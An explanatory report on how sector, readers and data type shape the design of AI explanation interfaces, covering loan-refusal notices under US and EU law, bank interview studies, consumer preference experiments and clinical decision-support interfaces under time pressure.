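# How application domain, users and data type shape the design of explanation interfaces for AI

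## What an explanation interface is and what constrains its design

An explanation interface is the part of an AI system that shows people why a model gave a particular output or how the model behaves in general. It may be a sentence in a letter, a bar chart beside a risk score, a coloured overlay on an X-ray, or a panel of sliders for trying other inputs. Researchers in explainable AI (XAI) have written many algorithms that compute explanations. Designers must separately decide what people see of these explanations and what they can do with them, and those decisions depend on the sector, who reads the explanation and the kind of data the model processes.

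### One refusal, three explanations

*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a bank's model turns down a loan application. The applicant is 32, earns $50,000 a year and has $4,000 in her account. She wants to know why the bank refused her and what she could do about it, so a short statement that her balance was too low and that she would have got the loan with $14,000 suits her.

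The loan officer, by contrast, has to decide whether to follow the model. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019), which presents IBM's open-source toolkit of explanation methods, suggests showing the officer earlier applicants who resembled this one and got the same result. An officer who has read hundreds of files can judge whether the resemblance matters. But *Creation of User Friendly Datasets* (2019), a case study of loan denials, argues that the explanation "your profile resembles that of someone else we refused" might help an AI scientist check the model but gives the applicant nothing to act on.

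The model's developers want to know where the model is more and less confident, so that they can improve it. This requires looking across many applications, so they have little interest in this one applicant. Arya and colleagues add a fourth reader, a bank executive who wants some assurance that the model bases its recommendations on sensible factors overall. For the executive, they propose a simpler model that people can read and that imitates the first.

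Arya and colleagues arrived at these pairings of reader and explanation by reasoning through a scenario, not by running an experiment with loan officers or applicants. The pairings are plausible starting points. User studies can test whether a given explanation helps its reader, and their results are less clear-cut.

### Computing an explanation and presenting it

*Human-XAI Interaction* (Chromik and Butz, 2021), a review of 91 publications, defines an explanation interface as the sum of all "outputs of an XAI system that the user can directly interact with". *X-SYS* (Labarta, Hoang and colleagues, 2026), a blueprint for building explanation systems, uses the same definition. The review also counts fixed pictures and texts, so the interface includes everything the system shows users, along with anything it lets them act on. A static interface shows the same explanation whatever the user does,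 while an interactive one lets the user ask for more detail, change an input to see what happens, or switch to another type of explanation.

The definition rests on a division that DARPA, the US military's research agency, made in its explainable AI programme between computing an explanation from the model and communicating it to a person. Chromik and Butz apply a different test to each stage. The first is whether the explanation accurately describes the model's behaviour, which researchers can measure without asking anyone. The second is whether the audience learns something useful, so the result depends on who the audience is. Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Technocratic XAI* that a designer can present the same set of computed scores as a bar chart, a table or a few sentences.

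The second stage can go wrong even when the first has gone right, as the refused applicant's case shows. The statement about $14,000 may be computed correctly, but she will read more into it than it contains. In the example of Günther and colleagues, she plans to raise her income to $55,000, save $5,000 a year and reapply at 34. That plan assumes that the advice will still hold when she is two years older and earning more. She would probably also assume that saving more than the suggested amount can't hurt. Both assumptions are false for some models, since the explanation guarantees a different decision at only one point. She can't tell which sort of model the bank uses.

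Their remedy is an "explanation card", which presents the explanation together with its limits. One card, for a small model trained on German credit data, advises the applicant to raise her savings to 100 DM. It adds that the advice holds as long as she does not open a checking account, and that a change in her job, among other things, may alter the decision. Few people would guess that opening a checking account could lead to a refusal. The system has to compute these limits before the card can show them, so showing more means calculating more, and the two stages are less separate than the DARPA scheme makes them look.

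### The main types of explanation

A *local* explanation accounts for one prediction, such as this refusal, while a *global* explanation describes the model's behaviour as a whole. Most of the other terms refer to what the explanation consists of.

*Feature attribution* gives each input a score for how much it contributed to the prediction. For example, the low balance might count heavily against the applicant and the steady income slightly in her favour. SHAP, the best-known method, divides the prediction among the inputs using a rule from game theory.

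A *counterfactual explanation* describes a change to the input that would have led to a different output. Wachter and colleagues introduced the type in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017). Their example was also a refused loan, in which the applicant earned £30,000 and would have been approved with £45,000. They noted that there are usually several such changes, and that the smallest is not always the most helpful to mention.

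*Example-based explanations* show similar or typical cases, like the earlier applicants on the loan officer's screen. *Rules* restate the model's behaviour as if-then statements ("if the balance is under $5,000 and there are no savings, refuse"). They often come from a simpler model trained to imitate the original, and are then only approximate. A *heatmap*, or saliency map, colours the parts of an image, text or signal that influenced the output.

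The categories overlap. Many heatmaps are feature attributions drawn on top of the input instead of listed beside it. Arya and colleagues classify SHAP as a local method, while Dhar and colleagues classify it as global. Both classifications are defensible because one can compute SHAP scores for a single case or pool them over many.

### The data and the form of the explanation can differ

An explanation can take a different form from the data the model processes. *A Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness in Explainable AI* (2026), which deals with detecting faulty machines from the noise they make, reports that explanations of sound models typically work on spectrograms. A spectrogram is a picture of a sound, with time along one axis and frequency along the other, so developers can explain a sound model visually by reusing the heatmap methods written for photographs.

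That is mostly for the developer's convenience, and it does not suit every user. *Explaining Speech Classification Models via Word-Level Audio Segments and Paralinguistic Features* (2023) observes that experts may know spectrograms well but that lay people can find them hard to read. *Listenable Maps for Audio Classifiers* (2024) describes an alternative that keeps the parts of the spectrogram that mattered and converts them back into sound, so that the user hears the explanation. Most developers have not done this, and *Bridging Neural Representations and Symbolic Semantics in Audio Classification* (2026) still describes many approaches in the field as visual or numerical.

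The form is therefore a choice, and designers who don't realize this tend to use whatever picture the explanation method produces by default.

### What makes something a constraint

In this report, a design constraint is a fact about the sector, the reader or the data that rules out some options or makes them harder to use. For example, where the law entitles a refused applicant to an explanation of her own case, an interface that describes only the model's general behaviour is ruled out. More often, a constraint only makes an option harder to use. A bank could show an applicant SHAP scores for thirty variables, but it would first have to teach her to read them. The type of data constrains design in a similar way. Readers can understand a score for "income" in a list, but a single pixel's score makes sense only when it is shown at the pixel's position in the image.

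Dhar and colleagues use an imagined hospital case to show how quickly constraints narrow the choice of explanation. A model estimates the risk that a patient with chronic heart failure will be back in hospital within 30 days. The user is a clinician with deep medical training but little knowledge of machine learning, who has to respond quickly to an alert. The hospital has little money for explanation tools. The clinician needs to understand this patient's risk, so the explanation must be local. It should point to factors the clinician can act on, which suggests feature attribution, and it must require little computation. They choose SHAP scores in a ranked bar chart, which suits someone used to reading lab results.

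I would not rely on every step of Dhar and colleagues' argument. They acknowledge that the general-purpose version of SHAP often needs hundreds of queries to the model, which causes noticeable delays, so their choice of SHAP as a method that needs little computation works only if the hospital uses a faster version built for its particular model.

Computing time constrains the design more generally. Labarta and colleagues note that explanation methods differ by orders of magnitude in how much computation they need, while research on human-computer interaction puts the longest delay users tolerate without losing their train of thought at about one second. An interface with a slider for "what if the balance were higher?" must therefore recompute the explanation in roughly that time. How much speed matters depends on the sector, reader and data. A slow method is workable for an auditor writing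 a yearly report but not for a clinician with an alert on the screen.

It makes sense to identify the application domain first, because it tends to determine the users and the data type. Lending involves applicants, loan officers and tables of financial data, and radiology involves doctors and scans.

### What researchers have built

The fullest count of existing designs is *Explanation User Interfaces*, a systematic review by Cappuccio, Esposito and colleagues (2025). Between June and December 2024, they searched three scholarly databases (ACM, IEEE Xplore and Scopus) for work that combined explanation, users and interfaces. The search returned 7,084 records, or 6,095 without duplicates. They dropped 1,023 for failing basic criteria, such as the standing of the journal or conference, and another 4,658 based on title and abstract. They read the remaining 414 in full and kept 142, then added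 four by following up citations, for a total of 146. Three researchers filtered the papers independently and agreed well (a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement).

| What they counted | Papers in each category | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | Health 38, finance and economics 20, general-purpose 15, language processing 13, AI and robotics 12, media and communication 10, education 9, recommender systems 7, networks 5, mobility 4, cybersecurity 3, agriculture 2, other 3 | 141 |
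| User | Domain experts 48, non-experts 38, AI experts 22, not specified 21 | 129 |
| Data type | Tabular 61, images 26, text 19, time series 13, video 6, multimodal 4, audio 2, generic 3, unknown 4 | 138 |

None of the sums reaches 146, perhaps because some papers propose only a framework, with no particular user or data type. The figures are good enough for rough proportions. Health and finance make up about two fifths of the domain count, and tabular data makes up more than two fifths of the data count.

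Certain domains tend to go with certain users and data types. Health interfaces mostly serve domain experts and explain models that work on patient records and medical images. Finance interfaces serve both professionals, such as analysts, and ordinary customers, and the data are usually tables and time series. General-purpose tools are aimed mostly at AI experts, who can adapt them to their own problems. Cappuccio and colleagues chart users against domains but describe the data types only in words, so the three-way pattern is their reading of the papers rather than a count of how often each combination occurs.

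Their figures also show that the form of an explanation can differ from the type of data being explained. Visual explanations appear 76 times and textual ones 50 times, far more often than images and text appear as data. Sound appears three times as a form of explanation and twice as a data type. One domain where they found spoken or audible explanations was mobility, where drivers have to watch the road.

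A second review, *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025), provides a partial check on these findings. It covers 100 articles containing 121 user studies, with a last search in January 2024. It also found mostly text and graphics, and only one article that delivered its explanations in speech. The "not specified" row in the user count seems to reflect a gap in reporting that extends beyond one review. Although the field insists on fitting explanations to readers, only 57 of the 121 studies reported what participants knew about the domain, and only 34 reported what they knew about AI.

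### What the counts cannot show

A design can be common without being good. Cappuccio and colleagues reviewed only papers that included a user study, but they did not require the study to have favorable results. They overlook this distinction at one point, when they suggest that mixing text with pictures may explain best because many designs do it. They may be right, but the mixture could equally be common because it is easy to produce or because researchers copy one another.

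User preference is also an unreliable guide to how well an interface works. Chromik and Butz cite one experiment in which the interfaces people preferred did not guarantee equally good performance, and another in which explanations with no content still left people feeling that they understood. Researchers are also unsure how explanations affect people's perceptions and, through them, real-world outcomes. This uncertainty prompted a review of 107 experimental user studies, according to the University of the Bundeswehr Munich's *Article by Prof. Peters in the journal Information Systems Frontiers*.

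The search excluded preprints, commercial products and new explanation methods that nobody had tried on users. Small counts, such as the two interfaces for audio data, therefore do not show that explanations are rarely needed for that type of data.

The search also ended in December 2024, which is a long time ago in this field. Cappuccio and colleagues list language models among the future challenges, but few of the interfaces they counted used one to write the explanation. A later study, *AI Knows Best?* (2025), had GPT-4 label material from tutoring sessions and compared five screens: no AI, the label alone, the label with written reasons, the label with highlighted passages, and the label with both. The participants were 47 trained tutors and 48 people recruited online. GPT-4 also wrote the reasons and chose the highlights, so the study used no separate explanation method.

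## Lending and other decisions about people, where law sets the content

When a US lender turns down a loan application, federal rules specify what it must tell the applicant and by when. The lender therefore has much less freedom than the researchers who built the tutoring screens, who could show written reasons, highlights, both or neither. For decisions about people, a designer should look up the sector's law before asking which explanation readers like or which method runs fastest.

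### What a US refusal notice must contain

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids discrimination in lending. Regulation B, which implements it, requires lenders to give reasons when they take "adverse action", such as refusing an application or closing a customer's account. According to *Comment for 1002.9*, official commentary from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the lender must notify the applicant within 30 days after the application is complete, and can either include the reasons in that letter or tell her that she may ask for them. A sample letter in the CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002* gives her 60 days to ask and the lender 30 days to answer.

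The lender must disclose the principal reasons. The CFPB sets no number, though it thinks more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. The reasons must match the factors the lender actually considered or scored, and the lender can't leave out a principal factor because it looks odd. If the age of the applicant's car lowered her score, the letter must list it, even if she can't see how it relates to repaying a loan.

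The rule does not require the lender to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so the lender can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". The applicant can guess the direction in that case, but if the factor is the age of her car, she may not know whether an older or a newer one would have helped. The notice is in effect a feature attribution without the numbers. The commentary also does not require a bank to tell a refused applicant that, for example, a balance of $14,000 would have got her the loan.

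Lenders also have some choice over how they pick the reasons. The commentary describes two methods for scoring systems and allows others that give substantially similar results. Both methods select the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below an average, either that of applicants who only just passed or that of all applicants.

The choice of comparison group can change which reason comes first. Suppose an applicant gets 10 points for occupation and 20 for length of residence. If the lender compares her with applicants near the pass mark, who averaged 25 and 28, her shortfalls are 15 and 8, and occupation comes first. If it compares her with all applicants, who averaged 24 and 38, her shortfalls are 14 and 18, and residence comes first. The lender could list both reasons here, but with dozens of variables the comparison group may determine which four appear in the notice. SHAP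 scores also depend on a comparison group, so a designer who uses them for notices has to choose one deliberately.

### A failing and a passing reason for the same refusal

Suppose the model refuses someone mainly because of her occupation. The case comes from the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), a policy statement on AI credit models that the agency has since withdrawn. The lender might consider these wordings:

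| Reason in the letter | Result | Why |
|---|---|---|
| "You did not reach our qualifying score" | Fails | Gives the outcome of the scoring, without a factor |
| "Insufficient projected income" | Probably fails | The model scored her occupation, not her income |
| "Type of occupation" | Passes | Names the factor that the model scored |

America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, a compliance note from a trade association, quotes the rule behind the first row. It is not enough for a lender to say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score, or to cite its own internal standards or policies. The CFPB wrote that the income wording in the second row would "likely fail" even if the lender believed occupation mattered because of future earnings. The circular gave no example of wording that would pass. But "Type of occupation" is one of the reasons listed in the CFPB's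 sample letter for credit scoring, and proper use of that letter satisfies the rule.

An applicant who reads "insufficient projected income" may look for extra work that would make no difference to the model. If the bank has recorded her occupation wrongly, she has no reason to check it. The generic wording could also hide discrimination, which notices are partly meant to expose. But a lender can comply with the notice rule by accurately stating a factor and still break the ban on discrimination by using it.

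One of the sample forms has a checklist of 23 common reasons and a line for "other", but the appendix does not allow a developer to map each model variable to the nearest box. For example, a lender that considers only references from banks must write "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references". Developers therefore have to base the explanation text on the variables the model uses, even if someone then has to find names for them that applicants understand.

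Specific reasons are harder to give when a lender relies on unusual data. The CFPB's 2023 circular discusses a lender that cuts a customer's credit limit because of where she shops. In the CFPB's view, "purchasing history" would probably not be specific enough as a reason, and the lender might have to disclose the type of shop, its location or the kind of goods.

A lender also cannot rely on a credit bureau's explanation of its score to explain why it refused credit. The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires anyone who acts against a person on the basis of a consumer report, including employers, landlords and insurers as well as lenders, to notify that person. If they used a credit score, they must disclose it with its key factors, usually four at most. The CFPB is explicit that those factors do not count as the lender's reasons for refusing, since they explain only the score and the Equal Credit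 Opportunity Act requires an explanation of the decision.

### The status of the circulars on complex models

In a 2022 circular, the CFPB told lenders not to use complex algorithms if doing so left them unable to give specific and accurate reasons, as ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB to lenders* (2022) reported. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both this circular and the 2023 circular on checklists as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. According to NCLC (2025), a consumer law centre, the agency withdrew 67 guidance documents that day, including these two. NCLC advises lawyers on how to keep using the withdrawn documents in court.

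Lenders must still give specific reasons in their notices after the withdrawal of the circulars, because that duty is in the Act and Regulation B. The warning about ticking the closest box is in the regulation's appendix. The circulars interpreted these rules and, by their own terms, imposed no legal requirements. The CFPB amended Regulation B in 2026, with effect from 21 July. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists three changes, none of them to the notice rules. The withdrawal removed the CFPB's own examples about occupation and shopping. They are still sensible readings of the text, but a court could disagree with them.

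The agency may since have restated its general position. *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (Liput, 2026), a column in a mortgage trade magazine, reports that on 5 May 2026 the agency issued Circular 2026-03, which holds lenders that use complex algorithms fully responsible for giving specific and accurate reasons. Its number and content closely resemble those of the withdrawn Circular 2022-03, so a lender should find the official text before relying on the circular.

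State law may require more. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that from 1 January 2027 banks in Colorado must disclose when they use AI in decisions that affect customers, show customers all the data the AI used to deny a loan or a new account, and let them correct mistakes. A letter with four reasons can't do that, so the bank needs something closer to an account page, where applicants can see their data and dispute an entry. The rules also cover loan servicing and debt collection, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026), so borrowers may need such a page long after the bank has approved them.

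### The European right to an explanation

SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), a commentary on the law and the research around it, describes the leading European case. An Austrian operator refused a customer, called CK in the court papers, a mobile phone contract worth ten euros a month after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. She asked how Dun & Bradstreet had reached its assessment. Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions, and an Austrian court found that the firm had not provided it. A Vienna court then asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what the firm had to disclose.

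The Court ruled on 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22, that the company has to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" clearly enough for the person to see what information about her went into the decision and how the company used it. The explanation must be concise, in plain language, and enable her to challenge the decision. Neither the algorithm itself nor an account of every computational step is enough.

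A bare formula fails that test even when it is complete and accurate. A typical scoring formula multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability. In principle, someone with the weights and her own file could recompute her score exactly, but most people could not do this, and those who could would still have to work out which inputs mattered in their case. CK could hardly have used the formula to argue with the operator.

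The Court also suggested that it might work to tell the person how far a change in her data "would have led to a different result", which is close to a counterfactual explanation. For the applicant marked down for her occupation, a European lender might list the data it used, say that her occupation lowered her score most, and add that the same file with a different occupation would have passed. She would learn considerably more from this than from "type of occupation", but, as with the $14,000 statement, she may assume that the advice will hold after the rest of her file has changed.

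The right to an explanation has three European sources, including the GDPR, and they differ in ways that affect the interface. The table follows SmarterArticles' account.

| Rule | Decisions it covers | What the person can ask for |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | Meaningful information about the logic, and what the processing means for her |
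| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | Credit assessments that involve automated processing of personal data | A clear explanation, human intervention, a chance to give her view, and a review |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Decisions based on the output of a listed high-risk system, with legal or similarly significant adverse effects | An explanation of the AI's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision |

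The GDPR rule covers decisions based solely on automated processing, so it does not apply when a human really makes the decision. But in the SCHUFA case of December 2023, the EU Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be the automated decision if the lender gives it a determining role. The company that calculates the score may then owe explanations to people who have never been its customers, as Dun & Bradstreet did. The credit directive, whose provisions apply from 20 November 2026, avoids this question because its rule applies even when automated processing is only part of the assessment.

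Article 86 applies to the organisation that uses the AI system to make a decision. Its scope includes creditworthiness assessments, recruitment, and risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance. Because it requires the organisation to explain the AI's role in the procedure, a chart of feature scores would be incomplete. The applicant also needs to know whether the model's output determined the decision or an officer weighed it with other evidence, and no explanation method can compute that from the model.

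Even a faithful explanation may not help someone challenge a decision. SmarterArticles describes work by three researchers in Germany who argue that, for mathematical reasons, people cannot use the most popular explanation methods to tell whether a decision about them was wrong. If the bank's records contain a default that never happened, a feature attribution will correctly show that the default lowered the score. The applicant can spot the error only if she sees the entry itself, which Colorado's requirement to show the data would allow and a better algorithm would not.

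### Trade secrets and gaming

Companies have two common reasons for disclosing less, which are that competitors might copy the model and that people might manipulate it. In the EU, under the ruling in C-203/22, a company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person sees. Member states also can't pass a blanket exemption for all trade secrets.

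An explanation's design affects how much of the model it exposes. A list of four factors without weights reveals little. A counterfactual reveals more because it identifies a combination of inputs that would get a different decision, and an interactive version would let users collect many of these. A company worried about its model being copied might therefore limit how many alternatives a person can try, while still explaining that person's own case properly.

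Kuiper, van den Berg and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Explainable AI in the Financial Sector*, found an example of the second concern. They held 13 interviews with 21 employees of three large Dutch banks and two supervisory authorities, covering consumer credit, credit risk and money laundering. One bank used a model to mark mortgage applications with traffic-light colours for its middle-office staff. The bank did not show those staff in detail how the model worked or reached its results, so that they could not game it. The model was a logistic regression with about ten variables, simple enough that the bank could easily have explained it.

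This example comes from one use at one bank, and the interviews did not measure whether gaming had been a problem or whether showing only colours led to worse decisions. Investigators of suspected money laundering at one bank got much more detail, with SHAP output showing which features had led the system to flag a transaction. The difference makes sense because investigators need leads to follow up, while someone who processes mortgages and wants them to go through could use the same detail to adjust an application until the light turned green.

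Staff who see only an amber light can't explain it to an applicant, and would struggle to carry out the review that the credit directive now lets applicants request. A bank that restricts what its middle office sees has to make sure that someone else who deals with applicants can see the reasons.

Kuiper and colleagues also asked interviewees which of ten kinds of information supervisors need, including the reasons for a particular outcome, the training data, the development process and the people accountable. The supervisors wanted all ten in every case. The paper's main finding is that banks thought supervisors needed less, but the banks disagreed with each other. On consumer credit, one bank thought six of the ten were relevant to supervisors and the other thought all ten were. On money laundering, one chose four, while the other chose nine and rated the tenth partly important. With so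 few respondents, these differences look as much like uncertainty about the rules as settled disagreement, and Kuiper and colleagues suggest that bank staff may have known the law less well than supervisors did.

Regulation sometimes constrains the model before anyone designs the interface. For models that set a bank's capital requirements, one supervisor expected at least three years of parallel use before approval, and banks mostly stayed with logistic regression. In ordinary consumer lending, Dutch limits on how much a person may borrow explained most refusals, so an interface that displayed model scores for those refusals would give the wrong reason.

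### What consumers prefer after good and bad outcomes

Designers still have choices within the legal limits, and Ramon, Vermeire and colleagues (2021) tested several of them in *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms*. They showed people pairs of explanations that differed in three ways at once, and used their choices to estimate how much each difference mattered. Each explanation was a counterfactual, a ranking of the important factors that favoured the decision, or a ranking that also included factors against it. It had either three or six factors, and these were either specific (a named website) or general ("sports websites").

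In the first study, 216 people each judged explanations for targeted adverts and for refused loans. For adverts, they preferred the one-sided ranking to the other two formats, and general factors to specific ones. For refused loans, they preferred specific factors to general ones, and the differences between formats were not significant.

The second study, with 960 people, covered only loans and varied the outcome (approved or refused) and the stakes (a laptop or a mortgage). After an approval, people disliked counterfactuals. Under the study's model, the chance of choosing the higher-scoring of two formats is 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where *d* is the gap between their scores and other things are equal. For an approved laptop loan, the two-sided ranking scored 0.873 and the counterfactual −0.917, a gap of 1.79. As a rough estimate, a respondent with average preferences would therefore choose the ranking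 about 86% of the time. After a refusal, the figure falls to about 57% for a laptop and 49% for a mortgage, and the differences between formats were not significant in either case.

According to the abstract, counterfactuals are unpopular "unless they follow a negative outcome". The data show only that people stopped disliking them in that case, not that refused applicants want them. This is still useful for a lender, because the decisions the law requires it to explain are usually refusals. A counterfactual doesn't seem to be unpopular after a refusal, and it comes close to what the European Court suggested.

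People also preferred specific factors in all four loan conditions, which fits the US requirement to give specific reasons. They preferred six factors to three in every condition except the refused laptop loan, where the difference was not significant. This is in slight tension with the CFPB's view that more than four reasons are unlikely to help, though the study did not compare four with six.

An important weakness of the study for this purpose is that respondents were choosing for a fictional consumer, and no one had lost a loan. Ramon and colleagues also measured only preference, not whether people understood the explanation, could spot an error or knew what to do next, which is what the legal duties are for. The formats looked different too, with numerical weights in the rankings, so some of the dislike of counterfactuals may have been dislike of plain text.

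### Questions to answer before drawing a screen

1. **Which events require an explanation?** In the US, a refusal can count before there is a formal application, if the lender evaluates someone's information and tells her that it would not approve her. A refusal by telephone still calls for a written notice, so the lender has to ask for her name and address.

2. **Who owes the explanation?** It may be the lender, the firm that supplied the score, or both. When several US lenders share one notice that gives reasons, it has to show which reasons belong to which lender.

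3. **Which part of the process made the decision?** If an applicant fails the automated score, the CFPB requires reasons from the score. If she passes it and an officer then refuses her, the reasons must come from the officer's review. If the score leaves her in a grey band and the officer refuses her, they must come from both. The system has to record the route each application took, or the interface can't produce the right reasons.

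4. **Can the system report the factors it really used, in time?** If it can't, the designer has a problem that no layout will fix, and the lender may need a different model.

5. **What does the reader have the right to do next?** Correcting an entry, giving her side and asking for a human review each need a control on the screen and somebody at the other end.

6. **Who should see less, and who decides that?** A bank may limit what its own staff see for fear of gaming. If it wants to withhold a trade secret from an applicant in the EU, the authority or court decides.

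7. **What will the supervisor ask for?** The Dutch supervisors wanted to know about training data, development and accountable staff. Most of that belongs in documentation that the bank keeps from the start of the project, since a screen for applicants has no use for it.

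## Clinical care and other expert work, where time and workflow set the form

Once designers know what the law requires, they should find out how much time the reader will have, what else she will be looking at, whether she can check the output against anything, and who is responsible for a mistake. A US lender has up to 30 days to explain a refusal, and the applicant can reread the letter as often as she likes. A doctor who gets a risk alert on a ward round may have less than a minute, while a patient talks to her and a medical record is open on the same screen.

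### What clinicians ask for

For *What Clinicians Want* (2019), Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues interviewed clinicians from intensive care units and emergency departments, who saw explanations largely as a way to justify their decisions to colleagues and patients. They wanted to see which facts about the patient had led to a prediction so they could compare it with their own judgement, especially when the two disagreed. They also wanted to know in which cases the model was likely to do badly. An interface can meet these requests without explaining how a neural network works. The requests make sense for people who have to defend their decisions whatever the model recommended.

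Jacobs, He and colleagues (2021) studied a less urgent decision, the choice of an antidepressant, in *Designing AI for Trust and Collaboration in Time-Constrained Medical Decisions*. Doctors have many antidepressants to choose from and few guidelines. After several rounds of design with clinicians, Jacobs and colleagues concluded that a tool for this choice should serve the patient and the clinician together, because the patient's preferences matter. It should also provide explanations on demand, mainly when its prediction departs from the current standard of care. Explaining every recommendation would use part of a short appointment to justify choices the clinician would have made anyway.

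Both studies record what clinicians wanted, which may differ from what improves their decisions. More recent work pays closer attention to the reader's state of mind. *From 911 to Hospital* (2026), a study of AI in emergency medical services, focuses on the short, intense stress of an active emergency. Stressed people take in less of the situation and think less flexibly, and they may reject a correct solution or rely too heavily on rules of thumb. Emergency staff already depend on such rules because they have little time and poor information. According to *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), researchers have identified thirty types of these rules that fail in emergency medicine. A ranked chart of a dozen factors suits these readers badly because weighing them takes the flexible thinking that stress reduces.

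### What researchers have built for medical experts

Cálem, Moreira and Jorge (2024), in *Intelligent systems in healthcare*, surveyed explanation interfaces that medical experts could use. Their March 2024 search returned 1,539 papers, from which they kept 42 interfaces. They excluded interfaces aimed at patients or the general public but kept general-purpose tools that might suit medical tasks, which make up 17 of the 42.

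Their taxonomy sorts the interfaces into five clusters by the main form of output and the main way of interacting with it. Direct manipulation means clicking, hovering or dragging on the picture, while indirect manipulation means using sliders, menus or buttons beside it.

| Cluster | Main output | Main interaction | Interfaces | Built for health care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual analytics | Charts | Indirect | 17 | 9 |
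| Interactive analytics | Charts | Direct | 14 | 10 |
| Image visualization | Images with heatmaps | Indirect | 6 | 5 |
| Networks | Nodes and links | Direct | 4 | 1 |
| Natural language | Text | Dialogue | 1 | 0 |

Charts are the main output in 31 of the 42, although Cálem and colleagues say that medical professionals mostly work with other material. The only dialogue tool was not built for medicine, and it predates the current assistants for clinicians, which can discuss almost anything in the record.

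The taxonomy also separates four styles of interaction, and this part of the survey is more useful to a designer. In the *exploration* style, by far the most common, the user examines the output in several ways, such as changing an input or looking up similar patients. *Control* lets her adjust the model. In the *supportive* style, she first examines the case in the software she already uses, then asks for a prediction when she wants one. *Contestability* lets her register disagreement, and the system acts on it.

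Only two of the 42 interfaces were supportive. One added explanations to a prescribing system, and the other was a tool for diagnosing tinnitus in which clinicians also recorded visits and treatment plans. None of the 42 offered contestability, so a doctor who thinks one of these systems is wrong can only ignore it, whereas a European loan applicant can now demand a review. Ignoring it protects her patient, but a colleague with a similar patient will get the same bad prediction.

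Cálem and colleagues found that interfaces with more ways to explore were usually also more complicated. They rated an interface as visually simple if it had fewer than six kinds of visual output and showed fewer than four at once. They based these thresholds on the averages of the interfaces they surveyed, so the rating is relative to other research prototypes. An interface rated simple could show three charts side by side, which could still be too many for an alert that interrupts a ward round.

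The survey cannot show which cluster works best, because the 42 papers had no standard method of evaluation. In user studies it cites, clinicians without a background in machine learning often misread feature attributions, the most common type of explanation in the survey. They found counterfactuals easier to interpret, though some worried that the advice in them was too general for a particular patient.

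### Advice under time pressure

The supportive style is based on the idea that people judge better if they think before they see the machine's answer. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) measured how much time this takes.

Their participants, recruited online, prescribed medicines to sick aliens. Each alien came with a list of symptoms and its own set of rules, such as "migraine and thirsty and bloating and low blood pressure → tranquilizers". Participants had to work out some symptoms from others, which made the puzzles slow to solve. An alien could have two correct medicines. The better one scored 1, the other 0.5 and a wrong one 0.

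The AI recommended a medicine and gave one such intermediate symptom as its reason ("because the alien includes the symptom(s): low blood pressure"). It picked the best medicine 60% of the time, the second-best 20% and a wrong one 20%. Some participants never saw this advice, some saw it with the question ("before"), and some saw it only after giving a first answer, which they could then change ("after"). A fourth group got a random mix of the three. Participants under time pressure saw two clocks, one for the whole session and one that counted down 60 seconds for each alien and turned red at zero, though they could take longer.

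In a first experiment with 159 people, the clocks appeared and disappeared every five minutes. This made for a poor comparison, because people who had worked against the clock kept up the pace after it disappeared. The second experiment therefore had 316 people work either with a clock for all 20 minutes or without one. In the table, overreliance is the share of second-best or wrong recommendations that people accepted.

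| Advice | Accuracy, no clock | Seconds, no clock | Overreliance, no clock | Accuracy, clock | Seconds, clock | Overreliance, clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 86 | – | 0.51 | 44 | – |
| Before | 0.77 | 76 | 0.41 | 0.74 | 41 | 0.59 |
| After | 0.79 | 79 | 0.36 | 0.76 | 55 | 0.44 |
| Mixed | 0.73 | 76 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 54 | 0.44 |

Without a timer, the three groups with advice did not differ significantly on any measure. With a timer, people who saw the advice first were 14 seconds faster per alien than those who saw it afterwards, with about the same accuracy. But they accepted 59% of the poor recommendations instead of 44%.

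Swaroop and colleagues conclude that early advice is the better trade-off when time is short, and *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* draws the same conclusion for emergency medicine. That is right if all errors are equally serious. The AI's advice was poor for about 40% of aliens, so people under time pressure took a poor recommendation for roughly 24% of all aliens when it came first and 18% when it came second. Average accuracy hides this difference because quick agreement also produced correct answers whenever the AI was right, and because a second-best medicine still scored half a point. In a hospital, some of that extra 6% could be serious, and a designer would want to know which cases they were before accepting them to save 14 seconds.

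In an exploratory analysis, Swaroop and colleagues split people into those who overrelied more on the AI and those who overrelied less, a tendency that stayed fairly stable through the session. For the first group, late advice on hard puzzles raised accuracy from 55% to 70%. The second group did about equally well either way but lost time by waiting. A possible compromise is therefore to delay advice for the first group only on hard cases, if the system can identify them.

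Everyone in the experiment who got a recommendation also got the reason for it, so the results concern the timing of advice and cannot show whether the reason helped. The reason was also unusually easy to check because the rules were on the same screen. Doctors can rarely check a risk score that way, and the participants had no medical training or real patients.

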